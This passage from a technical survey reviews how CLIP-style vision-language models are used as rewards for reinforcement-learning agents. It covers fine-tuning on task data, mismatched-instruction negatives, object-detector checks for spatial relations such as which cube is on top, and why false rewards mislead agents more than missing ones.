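The closest thing to a test of arrangement is a plot of the reward during one side collision, seen from above. With the smallest CLIP model, the reward stayed near −0.02. With the largest, it fell to −0.14 during the collision and recovered as the cars separated. The largest model therefore probably responds to something about two cars touching, though other parts of the image also changed. Ye and colleagues also found lower rewards in collision states than in other states, but did not control for the rest of the traffic.

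Even a perfect result on collisions would be weak evidence about the two stacks, because a collision is symmetrical. "A white car collides with a blue car" and "a blue car collides with a white car" describe the same event, so an encoder can ignore word order without doing worse.

### Captions written for the current scene

A fixed caption about colliding cars can't mention a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) keeps the fixed pair from *VLM-RL* and adds a caption written during training:

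1. An object detector looks for people, bicycles, motorcycles and animals in the front camera image.
2. If it finds any, a larger vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, looks at the last few frames and writes a description of the risk, such as "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead."
3. CLIP scores the camera image against this description, which takes the place of the unwanted caption in a second reward.

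In traffic that included pedestrians and cyclists, this raised the success rate to 57%, compared with 40% for a retrained *VLM-RL*. The average speed at collision fell from 10.1 to 1.8 km/h. On the test routes, however, *VLM-RL* did better on the paper's overall collision measure (0.10 against 0.20). When the researchers removed the explicit penalty for crashing, *VLM-RL* crashed in 17% of training episodes and *DriveVLM-RL* in 23%, although *DriveVLM-RL* had fewer extreme collisions. With three training runs per method, the overall advantage is uncertain.

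The formula is also flawed because CLIP measures how well the description fits the image, not how dangerous the situation is. If Qwen3-VL accurately writes that a pedestrian is waiting safely on the pavement, that description lowers the reward just as a warning would.

For the cubes, the larger model might correctly write "a blue cube is on a red cube". CLIP would then have to score that sentence against the image, and could again lose the information about which cube is on top. Letting the larger model decide whether the stack is correct would be simpler, but the reward would be much slower to compute.

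### Penalising similarity to the starting image

*Reward-Zero*, by Zhang and colleagues, subtracts a score for an image instead of a caption. With s₀ for the embedding of the episode's first image, it gives each state a value, called its potential:

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,(s\cdot g) - 0.3\,(s\cdot s_0)$$

The second term encourages the agent to leave the starting state. It depends on how much the current image resembles the first one, so it can change how the states of an episode rank, unlike Cui and colleagues' subtraction of the starting image.

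The penalty can easily dominate the potential despite its smaller weight. Cosines between images and captions change by hundredths, while the cosine between two images of the same scene can start at 1 and drop much further. For example, if an arm knocks both cubes off the table, the score with the goal caption might fall by 0.02 and the similarity to the first image by 0.10. The potential then rises by 0.016, even though the agent has made the goal harder to reach.

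Zhang and colleagues tested the potential on six successful robot episodes, each with frames at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The potential correctly scored 13 of the 18 forward steps as progress. The best versions of a pipeline in which a larger model first describes the image in words scored 12, but a one-step difference is no real evidence that the potential is more accurate. The potential rose at every step in only two of the six episodes.

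The test also favours the penalty, because the first frame has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself. Any visible change therefore counts as progress unless the score with the goal caption falls enough to outweigh it, which makes the first step of each episode easy to get right. If all six first steps were among the 13 correct ones, the potential got only 7 of the 12 later steps right. It had the same advantage in the direct comparison of 0% with 100%, which it passed in all six episodes.

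Zhang and colleagues say the penalty helps in practice, but they did not test their method without it. Their ablations vary the size of a bonus for nearing completion and how often the reward is computed.

The signal was strong for opening a drawer and for a four-legged robot walking to a target, where the image changes a lot. It was weaker for inserting a peg and stacking cubes. After CLIP resizes the image, the peg is about 7 pixels wide, while the encoder divides the image into 32-by-32-pixel patches. A model with smaller patches might track the peg better, but that alone wouldn't teach it the order of the cubes.

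Zhang and colleagues trained policies with *Reward-Zero* added to a hand-written reward that already guided the agent towards the goal. On the walking task, the agent learned faster and succeeded more often than with the hand-written reward alone. This result doesn't show that an agent could learn from the language reward by itself, or how much the starting-image penalty contributed. Luo and colleagues warn that simply adding similarity scores to a task reward can change which policy is best, so a gain on one task may not carry over to others.

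The stacking goal was "The red cube is stacked on the green cube", which is almost our example. Zhang and colleagues scored only frames from successful episodes, so they never scored a green cube on a red one. Because the two stacks would differ from the starting image by about the same amount, the penalty could hardly separate them, and the reward would again depend on how CLIP scores the goal caption.

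## Fine-tuning on task data

Task fine-tuning trains CLIP further on images from the agent's own environment. This is less convenient than using CLIP unchanged, because a person or program has to describe the images, but the training data can then include scenes that web captions lack, such as the same two cubes stacked in both orders.

### A thousand images of three objects

In *Towards a Unified Agent with Foundation Models*, Di Palo, Byravan and colleagues (2023) needed a yes-or-no reward for a simulated robot arm that stacks a red, a blue and a green object. A language model split each task into subgoals, and CLIP judged from camera images whether the arm had reached a subgoal. Untuned CLIP often didn't help because it gave true and false descriptions of an image very similar scores, which made it hard to set a threshold between them.

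They therefore collected images of the objects in various positions and used a program to caption them from the positions recorded by the simulator. Precision (the share of accepted descriptions that are true) and recall (the share of true descriptions that the model accepts) both rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, and about 1,000 images were enough for the task.

So few images may suffice because the captions are so alike. They take only two forms, "The robot is grasping X" and "The X is on top of Y", which makes nine sentences for three objects. If all nine are equally common, a random batch of 32 contains the swapped version of any stacking caption, with X and Y reversed, three or four times on average. In CLIP's original training, a caption and its swapped version almost never appeared in the same batch. This task data therefore supplies hard negatives that nobody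 has to write, as well as images of the reversed stack, which false captions alone can't provide.

Di Palo and colleagues don't report how often the tuned model confused a stack with its reverse, but its precision is indirect evidence. For an image of a finished stack, an encoder that ignores word order accepts both the correct caption and its reverse, or neither, so at most half of the stacking captions it accepts for such images can be true. Good precision therefore means that the model had learned something about word order, unless finished stacks were rare in the test images.

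Their agent kept every episode in which the simulator or CLIP signalled success, and learned to imitate it up to that moment. They preferred high precision to high recall because a false positive adds a bad example to copy, whereas a missed success only means that the agent needs more episodes.

The method worked well on the hardest task, stacking all three objects, where random actions need more than a million steps on average to succeed once. The agent with CLIP's subgoal rewards learned quickly, while one with only the simulator's reward never received a reward. The experiment didn't include an agent trained with untuned CLIP, so it doesn't show how much of this success came from fine-tuning. In a later experiment, the agent learned to put red on blue, then blue on green, then green on red. That sequence has no opposite stacks, such as red on blue and blue on red, so the experiment didn't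 test whether the agent could learn both.

### Letting CLIP locate the objects

A designer whose simulator records every position could also compute the reward from those positions. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, did without this information. Their method exploits the fact that CLIP recognises objects much better than relations:

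1. A robot arm moves at random, with the objects in random starting positions, while cameras record images.
2. For each object named in the task, such as "red block", a technique called Grad-CAM finds the part of the image that contributes most to CLIP's match with the phrase. This gives the object's position in the image.
3. Fixed rules turn the positions into captions. For example, one object is "on top of" another if it is slightly higher and their horizontal positions nearly agree. "In front of" requires a second camera.
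4. CLIP trains on these images and captions with its usual contrastive loss.
5. During policy training, the agent earns 1 if the goal caption outscores a set of other captions, and 0 otherwise.

They tested the reward on pushing a blue puck close to a yellow one, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing a yellow block to the right of a red one. Agents rewarded by untuned CLIP failed at all three. Agents with the tuned reward did as well as agents rewarded from the objects' true positions.

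The placing task is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model a spatial arrangement well enough to train an agent, because swapping the objects changes the meaning of "to the right of". The stacking task is less clear evidence, because Mahmoudieh and colleagues describe success as the yellow block being within a set horizontal and vertical distance of the red one, which doesn't specify which block is on top.

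The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because only the tuned reward uses contrast prompts. Contrast prompts alone probably wouldn't have been enough, though, since untuned CLIP barely beat chance on What'sUp's spatial captions.

### Telling opening from closing

Shibata, Deguchi and Taguchi (2024), in *CLIP Feature-Based Randomized Control Using Images and Text for Multiple Tasks and Robots*, measured more directly what fine-tuning adds. Their score compares the change between two successive images with an instruction g and its opposite g′, such as "open a drawer with a drawer handle" and "close a drawer with a drawer handle". With text embeddings of length 1, it is

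$$\frac{(s_t-s_{t-1})\cdot(g-g')}{\lVert s_t-s_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Baseline projection uses the same direction, g − g′, when the baseline caption describes the unwanted outcome. Fine-tuning can make the image embeddings vary along this direction.

Each training example has two images from the same task. If the second is closer to the goal, the change from first to second should match the instruction, and the reverse change should match its opposite. Shibata and colleagues collected 100,000 images from six tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They then checked how often the sign of the score correctly showed which of two images was closer to the goal. The table gives results in per cent for the smaller of two CLIP models.

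| Task | Correct sign, untuned | Correct sign, tuned | Task success, untuned | Task success, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 50 | 94 | 59 | 93 |
| Open drawer | 49 | 95 | 22 | 94 |
| Close door | 55 | 97 | 96 | 99 |
| Open door | 63 | 94 | 17 | 82 |
| Close window | 52 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| Open window | 68 | 91 | 87 | 90 |

Fine-tuning raised the score's accuracy from not much better than guessing to at least 90% on every task. The success rates are weaker evidence that fine-tuning helps, because untuned CLIP closed the door in 96% of trials even though its score was right only 55% of the time. The controller also steers the gripper towards the handle's known position, which may be enough to push a door shut.

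These results come from a controller that tries a random movement and then moves in the direction that raises the score, so no policy was trained on the score. The captions also differ by only one word, "open" or "close", so the text encoder doesn't need to represent word order. But the images contain the same objects in both cases, so the model must have learned to recognise how those objects moved.

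In *CLIP-Motion*, Dang and Edelkamp (2023) trained policies on a score for pairs of images. They fine-tuned CLIP to match the images before and after an action with a short description of the movement, such as reaching for an object or grasping it. Movements that come later in the task receive a higher score. Each task required 100,000 labelled examples, many of them from failed episodes so that the model could learn to recognise useless movements.

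On six Meta-World tasks, this reward produced better agents than either a CLIP model tuned to match single images with the goal or Meta-World's own reward, which uses true distances. But some agents did much worse than those given the same movement rewards computed from the simulator's true state. Dang and Edelkamp attribute this to CLIP's prediction errors.

### Learning progress from demonstrations

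Later frames in a recording of a successful demonstration are usually closer to the goal, so their order provides labels with almost no extra work. Several methods fine-tune a contrastive model on such labels, but they use different models and data, which makes their losses hard to compare. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested six losses on the same model (the base version of SigLIP 2) with the same data.

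The data were 132 expert demonstrations from Meta-World, three for each of 44 tasks, filmed by three cameras. Three other tasks (pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door) served as tests. The six losses were:

- **Triplet.** A later frame has to match the caption better than an earlier frame of the same demonstration does.
- **TCN with text.** The later frame also has to beat a frame from another demonstration.
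- **R3M.** This adds a term to TCN with text that places frames close in time near each other.
- **VIP with text.** The match with the caption has to grow over time like an estimate of future reward.
- **VIP with text and images.** This adds the same requirement for the match with a later frame.
- **LIV.** This adds an ordinary contrastive loss between final frames and captions to both VIP terms.

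For the first test, Roy and colleagues took pairs of moments from random and mediocre attempts and checked whether the model gave the higher score to the moment with the higher true reward. For the second, they measured the rank correlation between score and time in 50 expert episodes per task, which is 100% if the score always rises and −100% if it always falls. The door column averages the scores from the three cameras.

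| Loss | Correct order of two moments | Correlation with expert progress | Correlation, door only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 46.9% | −18% | 12% |
| LIV | 52.1% | 34% | −1% |
| VIP, text and images | 56.1% | 29% | −19% |
| VIP, text | 58.1% | 32% | −31% |
| TCN, text | 65.9% | 60% | 10% |
| R3M | 66.4% | 61% | 14% |
| Triplet | 68.9% | 63% | 7% |

Without fine-tuning, the model put pairs in the correct order slightly less often than chance, and its score tended to fall as an expert pressed the button. The simplest loss gave the best averages, although its lead over R3M was small. Fine-tuning on only 132 demonstrations gave a useful improvement on tasks outside the training set.

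None of the losses produced a score that tracked an expert opening a door, even though the triplet model ordered 65% of the door pairs correctly. The score might, for instance, distinguish random movement from a sensible approach without rising steadily once the gripper starts to pull. Roy and colleagues suggest that multi-step tasks need other methods. They trained no agents, so it is unknown how useful these scores would be as rewards.

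For one demonstration with caption g, the triplet loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ s_i\cdot g - s_j\cdot g + m\bigr), \qquad i<j$$

where s_i is an earlier frame, s_j a later one, and m the margin by which the later frame should win. The caption is the same in both terms, and the negative example is an earlier frame of the same episode. The loss therefore teaches the model what progress looks like, but it doesn't require the model to give the end of a different task a low score.

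Suppose some demonstrations stack red on blue and others stack blue on red. An encoder that ignores word order gives both goal captions the same embedding. If every finished stack outscores every earlier frame by at least m, the loss is zero for both tasks, even though either stack would earn the full reward under either caption. To learn the difference, the encoder needs the final frame of the other demonstration as a negative. If the two stacks tie, the loss on that comparison is m, which gives training a signal to separate them.

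TCN with text includes frames from other demonstrations as negatives. Like a reward, it holds the caption fixed and compares images. But with 44 varied tasks, the other frame will usually show different objects, so the model can pick the right frame just by recognising the objects. In these experiments it did slightly worse than the triplet loss, though neither test measures whether a score changes when the caption does.

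### Tuned rewards that did worse than a novelty bonus

The strongest evidence against relying on task fine-tuning comes from Huang and colleagues, who used fine-tuned models as rewards in three games. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game, Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game with very sparse rewards, and the Minigrid task is to touch objects in a given order. In each game, a list of instructions guides the agent towards the goal.

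They fine-tuned CLIP on pairs of expert play and instructions, using about 80,000 pairs each for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. One version of the reward scores only the latest frame, while the other combines several frames. They also tuned X-CLIP, which had been pretrained on video, but it did no better than CLIP. In Crafter, only 21% of the matches X-CLIP accepted were correct, so they used CLIP to reward the agents.

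Before training any agents, the researchers altered matching pairs of video clips and instructions so that the play in the clip no longer fulfilled the instruction. They reversed the frames, added "do not" to the instruction, put two tasks in the wrong order, or cut out one of the two. The tuned models still gave these pairs high scores.

Huang and colleagues had used similar altered pairs as hard negatives in tuning, so a lack of such negatives probably doesn't explain the result. They don't specify which kinds they used or how many, and they didn't test a version without them, so the negatives may have helped somewhat. No training could fix the reversed order for the version that scores only the latest frame, because a single frame doesn't show what came before it.

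The next table compares the agents. All of them also received the game's own sparse reward. The novelty bonus, from a method called DEIR, rewards the agent for observations it hasn't seen before and uses no language. The score combines success rates over the instructions, and higher is better.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
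| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Tuned CLIP, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Tuned CLIP, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Latest frame and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Several frames and novelty bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Agents did worse with the tuned rewards than with the novelty bonus or with no added reward. In Minigrid and Crafter, adding the tuned rewards to the novelty bonus removed much of its benefit. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

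These failures were only partly due to CLIP. Crafter's fixed list of instructions handicapped the agent because it didn't cover zombie attacks, and Minigrid's plain geometric shapes look very different from the pictures in CLIP's original training data. The results are therefore clearer evidence that these rewards failed than that insensitivity to composition caused every failure.

### Why a precise model can still reward the wrong states

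In Crafter, the tuned model's precision on test data was 98%, yet the agents did badly. (The reported F1 score of 0.85 and recall imply a precision nearer 76%, so the 98% may be too high.) Huang and colleagues blame situations that the expert data don't cover. An agent at the start of training behaves nothing like an expert, and it later seeks out whatever the model overrates.

Even in familiar situations, precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a fifth of the test pairs are true matches and the model has 98% precision and 97% recall. It then wrongly accepts about 0.5% of the false pairs. If a beginner agent fulfils the instruction at only one moment in a thousand, the same error rates give a precision of about 16%, so about five out of six rewards are false.

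One remedy is to keep fine-tuning the vision-language model on what the agent does during policy training, as *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does. *FuRL* also runs an exploring policy alongside the one that maximises the reward, so the agent depends less on a reward that may be wrong. Huang and colleagues cite *FuRL* but didn't try such tuning, which they consider too resource-intensive for large models. For the two cubes, its advantage would be that the agent's own wrong stacks could become training images, provided something labels them as wrong.

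### Why false rewards hurt more than missing ones

Suppose a half-trained arm succeeds in 20% of its attempts at the right stack and 60% of its attempts at the wrong one. If a right stack earns a reward of 1 only half the time and a wrong stack earns nothing, trying for the right stack earns 0.1 on average and trying for the wrong one earns 0. The agent learns slowly, but it learns to build the right stack. If a right stack always earns 1 and a wrong one always earns 0.5, trying for the right stack earns 0.2 on average and trying for the wrong one earns 0.3. The agent then practises the wrong stack, although the right one would earn twice as much once it had the skill to build it.

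Huang and colleagues tested the effect of false rewards without CLIP's other errors. In three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, they computed instruction rewards from the agent's true position and then added errors. With "near misses", the agent gets a small reward for coming near a target. With "wrong order", it gets rewards for later instructions even if it has skipped earlier ones. The novelty bonus here is RND, a different method from the one above. The learning score is higher for agents that earn the game's reward sooner.

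| Added reward | Learning score | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Perfect instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and perfect instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus and wrong order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

In the third row, the extreme case of missing rewards, the agent gets nothing for any instruction and still always reaches the exit. Both kinds of false reward are worse. With rewards in the wrong order, agents kept walking to the locked door for the last instruction's reward without first fetching the key. Fulfilling every instruction would still have earned the maximum reward, so the best policy hadn't changed, but the agents rarely found it.

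Their theoretical argument adapts a result by Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021). The added reward implies an estimate h(s) of how much future reward each state promises. Let V*(s) be the true value of the state under the best policy, and Ṽ*(s) its best value once the added reward is included. The loss from learning with this estimate is at most proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\bigl(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\bigr)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\bigl(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

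where γ is the discount factor and β, from 0 to 1, sets how little the agent relies on the estimate. The first sum follows the best policy π*, and the second follows the agent's own policy π.

Missing rewards make h too low, which increases the first sum. That sum runs over the best policy's path, which is fixed, so it can't grow as the agent learns. False rewards make h too high, which increases the second sum. That sum runs over the states the agent visits, and it can keep growing because the agent learns to visit overrated states more often. If h is conservative enough everywhere, the second sum is never positive. The simulated experiment is more convincing evidence than this upper bound, because a larger bound doesn't prove a larger loss.

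### Paying once, above a threshold

The original scheme rewards the agent at every step until it has collected 2 points for an instruction, then moves on to the next instruction. An agent with a cosine of 0.5 at every step would collect 2 points in four steps, even if it did nothing. Huang and colleagues instead give a single reward when the score passes a threshold, which they set so that about 90% of the true matches in a separate set of examples pass.

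A second change subtracts the instruction's recent frequency, the share of steps at which its score passed the threshold under the previous version of the policy. Together the two changes give a reward called BiMI:

$$r = \max\bigl(\mathbf{1}[\text{score}\ge\text{threshold}]-\text{frequency},\ 0\bigr)$$

An instruction that seems fulfilled half the time therefore pays 0.5, while a rare one pays almost 1.

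| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest frame, original | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Latest frame, paid once | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Latest frame, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Latest frame, BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Several frames, original | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Several frames, paid once | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| Several frames, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
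| Several frames, BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Giving the reward only once helps a lot in Minigrid and slightly in Crafter, but makes little difference in Montezuma's Revenge. Subtracting the frequency hurts in Crafter, where agents have to drink and eat repeatedly to survive. The best result is in Montezuma's Revenge, where BiMI with the novelty bonus scores 0.267 or 0.279, compared with 0.174 for the bonus alone. The combination barely improves on the bonus alone in Minigrid and scores well below it in Crafter.

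The threshold limits the reward an agent can get from mediocre scores, but it doesn't change how the model ranks scenes. If the two stacks of cubes get the same score, both pass or both fail. Subtracting the frequency doesn't help either, because when a policy often builds the wrong stack, the subtraction lowers the reward for both stacks.

### Mismatched instructions as negatives

Some methods for robots also use negatives that pair a successful demonstration with the wrong instruction. This corrects a gap in the triplet loss, because the model can no longer give every successful episode a high score regardless of the instruction. How much the model learns about arrangement depends on which wrong instruction is used. If the demonstration shows a red cube being placed on a blue one, the model can reject "open the drawer" just by recognizing which objects are present, but to reject "put the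 blue cube on the red cube" it must recognize which cube is on top.

*ReWiND* (2025) is one of these methods. In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) group it with rewards that measure progress through demonstrations, and warn that such rewards can be unreliable when the demonstrations are poor. Their method chooses its mismatches more deliberately. It trains a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to actions. Such policies usually learn by imitation, so they see only correct actions.

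*CounterAlign* uses mismatched examples to train a network, called a discriminator, to recognise when the instruction, the image and the next few actions don't belong together. Its output is combined with that of a second discriminator, which compares the policy's actions with the expert's, to form the reward for further training on the stored demonstrations. The first discriminator takes all three inputs together and returns one probability, so unlike a contrastive model such as CLIP, it isn't limited to the cosine between an image vector and a text vector.

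Kondoh and colleagues tested the policy on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes familiar robot tasks in several ways. The table shows their success rates, averaged over the benchmark's four task groups, for the two changes that a policy can't handle by repeating memorised movements. Each row from the third on adds one component to the row above.

| Training | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
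| Imitation only | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no mismatches | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| + mismatched instructions and actions | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| + a term against overconfident outputs | 41.0% | 35.8% |
| + ambiguous pairs, treated as unlabelled | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| + similar instructions when estimating values | 40.8% | 41.0% |

Mismatches alone barely help, but with the later additions, they raise success on changed tasks by about ten points over reinforcement learning without them. On a real robot, the full method beat imitation on all four tasks, though with only ten trials per task. When putting dishes in a rack, for example, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 60% for imitation.

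The method chooses a wrong instruction whose demonstrations have images and actions moderately similar to those in the current demonstration, rather than by comparing the sentences. If the demonstrations are too different, the mismatch is too easy to detect. The method also excludes instructions whose demonstrations are too similar, because the "wrong" instruction may be right for the current demonstration.

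That filter could remove the swapped instruction for the two cubes. Suppose the cubes trade places between demonstrations, so the arm makes the same movements to put red on blue in one and blue on red in another. If the image features used for the comparison don't capture which cube is where, the two demonstrations look nearly identical, and the filter excludes the swapped instruction as too similar to be a safe negative. A designer who wants to train on that mismatch would have to add it by hand.

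## Splitting the goal into parts checked by object detectors

All the repairs so far rely on a neural network to judge which cube is on top. A designer can instead use a network only to find the two cubes, then compare their positions with a few lines of code. Mahmoudieh and colleagues used such rules to write captions for fine-tuning, but here the rules produce the reward directly.

### From a sentence to three checks

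For "a red cube on a blue cube", the method works like this:

1. A language model or a grammar parser turns the sentence into predicates: there is a red cube, there is a blue cube, and the red cube is above the blue cube.
2. A text-prompted detector looks for each cube. Such a detector takes an image and a short phrase, and returns boxes around the regions that match the phrase, each with a confidence.
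3. Code compares the positions of the two boxes.
4. The agent earns 1 if all three predicates hold, and 0 otherwise.

*SANEval* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, uses a language model to split the prompt into parts and stores each relation as an ordered triplet, such as ⟨dog, left_of, cat⟩. Swapping the dog and the cat in the prompt gives a different triplet, and no later step merges the parts into a single vector, which could lose their order.

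Suppose the camera is level with the table and each cube is 40 pixels high in the image. The rule for "above" might require the centre of the red cube's bounding box to be at least 20 pixels higher than the centre of the blue cube's, and within 20 pixels of it horizontally. The red centre is 40 pixels higher in the correct stack, which passes the check, and 40 pixels lower in the swapped stack, which fails. The results are the same if the detector misplaces both boxes by 5 pixels. A CLIP reward has to distinguish the same two images by a score difference of a few thousandths.

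After a sentence is split into parts, the parts still need to be checked against the image. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, parsed Winoground captions into triplets and added a term to CLIP's score that depends on how the two captions' triplets differ. CLIP's group score stayed at 9.0%. The term is the same for both images, so it could not change which image scores higher for a given caption.

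### Finding the red cube and not just a cube

The detector still has to match colours to objects. If it ignores colour words and returns both cubes for each phrase, some "red cube" box will be above some "blue cube" box in either stack, so both stacks will earn the reward and be tied again.

Current detectors have trouble with fine-grained descriptions. *DSAA* (2026) finds this problem in Grounding DINO, a widely used text-prompted detector that otherwise locates objects well. Its fix raised the detector's average precision on FG-OVD, a benchmark of detailed object descriptions, by 20.5 points. *GUIDED* (2026) started from another detector and raised its FG-OVD average from 43.2 to 66.4, partly by fine-tuning on the benchmark's data. The fine-tuning lowered precision on ordinary object detection from 41.6 to 36.2, but training on both kinds of data brought it back to 41.9 and still gave an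 FG-OVD average of 65.5.

Relations between objects are best left out of the detector's prompt. Given the prompt "suitcase on the conveyor belt", *GUIDED* can pick a suitcase beside the belt, because the boxes around the suitcases might not include the belt.

Colour can also have its own check. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark for image generators, first detects objects by type. It then crops the image to one object's box, replaces the background with grey, and has CLIP choose among the possible colours. The next table shows how well the colour checks matched human judgements, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

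| Image given to CLIP | One coloured object | Two objects in two colours |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Cropped to the object | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Background greyed out | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between people | 0.55 | 0.65 |

On two-object images, the same CLIP model goes from chance to three quarters of the human level once one of the objects is out of view. This fits the earlier results from matching crops with phrases. When both cubes are the same type, the detector has to return two separate boxes, but Ghosh and colleagues found that it sometimes merges overlapping objects of one type. This could easily happen with a stack.

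### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

The three checks give an agent nothing until the stack is complete, while even the crude word-counting reward paid more when the second cube came into view. A rule based on distances can restore some guidance. *FORGE-Tree* (2025), a method for planning robot movements, replaces the yes-or-no test for "on top of" with a graded penalty. Let d be the horizontal distance between the two objects and h the height of the first above the second. The penalty is

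$$\phi = \max(0,\ d-\delta)^2 + \max(0,\ h_{\min}-h)^2$$

where δ is the largest sideways offset allowed and h_min the smallest height difference. (The paper prints the first bracket as δ − d, which would penalise objects for being lined up, so this version reverses the sign.) The score is 1/(1 + exp(γφ)), with γ setting how fast it falls. Because φ is never negative, the score never exceeds ½.

For cubes with 4-centimetre sides, δ = 1, h_min = 4 and γ = 0.05, the scores are as follows.

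| State | d | h | φ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube on the table, 10 cm from the blue one | 10 | 0 | 97 | 0.01 |
| Cubes side by side, touching | 4 | 0 | 25 | 0.22 |
| Red cube lifted, 3 cm to one side | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Red cube on blue cube | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue cube on red cube | 0 | −4 | 64 | 0.04 |

The score rises with progress toward the correct stack. The wrong stack scores lower than two cubes side by side, so an agent rewarded this way has an incentive to take the wrong stack apart.

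However, this formula needs real heights, and a bounding box in one image gives only a position in that image. So a red cube behind the blue one can count as a stack, as with the single-camera rewards described earlier. Adding a second camera or a depth sensor can prevent this.

The boxes don't show contact either. An arm that holds the red cube just over the blue one produces nearly the same boxes as a finished stack. A designer could add a predicate that the gripper is empty, or require the cubes to stay in place for several frames after the arm withdraws. The gripper may also hide a cube just as the agent places it, and then there is no box to check.

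Some relations have no simple geometric rule. For example, a person riding a horse and a person jumping over one can have similar bounding boxes. Even a rule for "under" can fail. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GenEval 2* that GenEval's box rule would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the table's box largely contains the suitcase's.

### How the errors combine

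If each of the three checks is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.857$$

About one correct stack in seven receives no reward. With ten predicates, the share of correct results that are rewarded falls to 60%. To reward 95% of correct stacks, each of the three checks would need to be right about 98.3% of the time.

The checks are much less likely to accept the swapped stack than to reject a correct one. Both cubes are present, so each cube's check passes 95% of the time, but the relation check must wrongly pass, which happens 5% of the time. The probability that all three pass is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 4.5%. Requiring every check to pass therefore causes more missed rewards than false ones, and Huang and colleagues found that missed rewards do less harm.

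That advantage shrinks when the agent gets many chances. If a wrong stack stands for 20 frames and errors are independent between frames, the probability of at least one false reward is about 60%. Requiring the check to pass on three frames in a row would nearly eliminate these false rewards.

But real errors are not independent. If the detector mixes up the two colours, that one mistake reverses the relation while both existence checks still pass. Errors also repeat from frame to frame. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted artificial objects at random places on the road in street images and found that Grounding DINO's misses clustered in particular places, which changed with the prompt. If false acceptances cluster in the same way, waiting for three frames won't help, and an agent that searches for reward can learn to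 build the wrong stack where the check fails.

### VICtoR: stages, motions and progress

Di Palo and colleagues had a language model split robot tasks into subgoals for CLIP to judge. In *VICtoR*, Hung, Lo and colleagues (2024) built a reward for long tasks that relies more on judging individual objects. When the task is to move a block into a closed drawer, for example, a score for the whole image may reward the arm for bringing the block over while the drawer is still shut.

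1. GPT-4 splits the task into stages. For each stage, it lists the states the objects should be in at the start and the motions the robot has to make. With a prompt that listed all the possible states and motions, it did this correctly for 96% of 50 test tasks.
2. MDETR, a text-prompted detector, finds each object. A classifier built on CLIP's encoders looks at the cropped image and picks the object's state, such as "the drawer is closed".
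3. The current stage is the one whose listed states all match. If none does, the system assumes the first stage.
4. A fine-tuned CLIP model estimates which motion the robot is making and how far along it is.

These estimates combine into a potential, which is 36 times the number of motions already completed plus the progress within the current one. The agent's reward is the change in potential since the previous step. Every agent also received a reward for true success.

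The table compares success rates in per cent. LIV is one of the losses Roy and colleagues compared, and LOReL is a classifier that predicts whether the change since the first image fits the instruction.

| Task | Success reward only | LIV | LOReL | VICtoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up block | 0.0 | 98.6 | 88.8 | 98.8 |
| Move block into drawer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.9 |
| Open drawer, switch on light | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 66.1 |
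| Open box, pick up block | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.1 | 96.4 |
| Open drawer, move block into it | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.6 |
| Switch on light, open drawer, reach block | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 70.9 |
| Open box, switch on light, pick up block | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 57.7 |

VICtoR's lead is large, but these results leave out detection errors. To save time, Hung and colleagues trained the policies with ground-truth object locations from the simulator instead of MDETR's detections.

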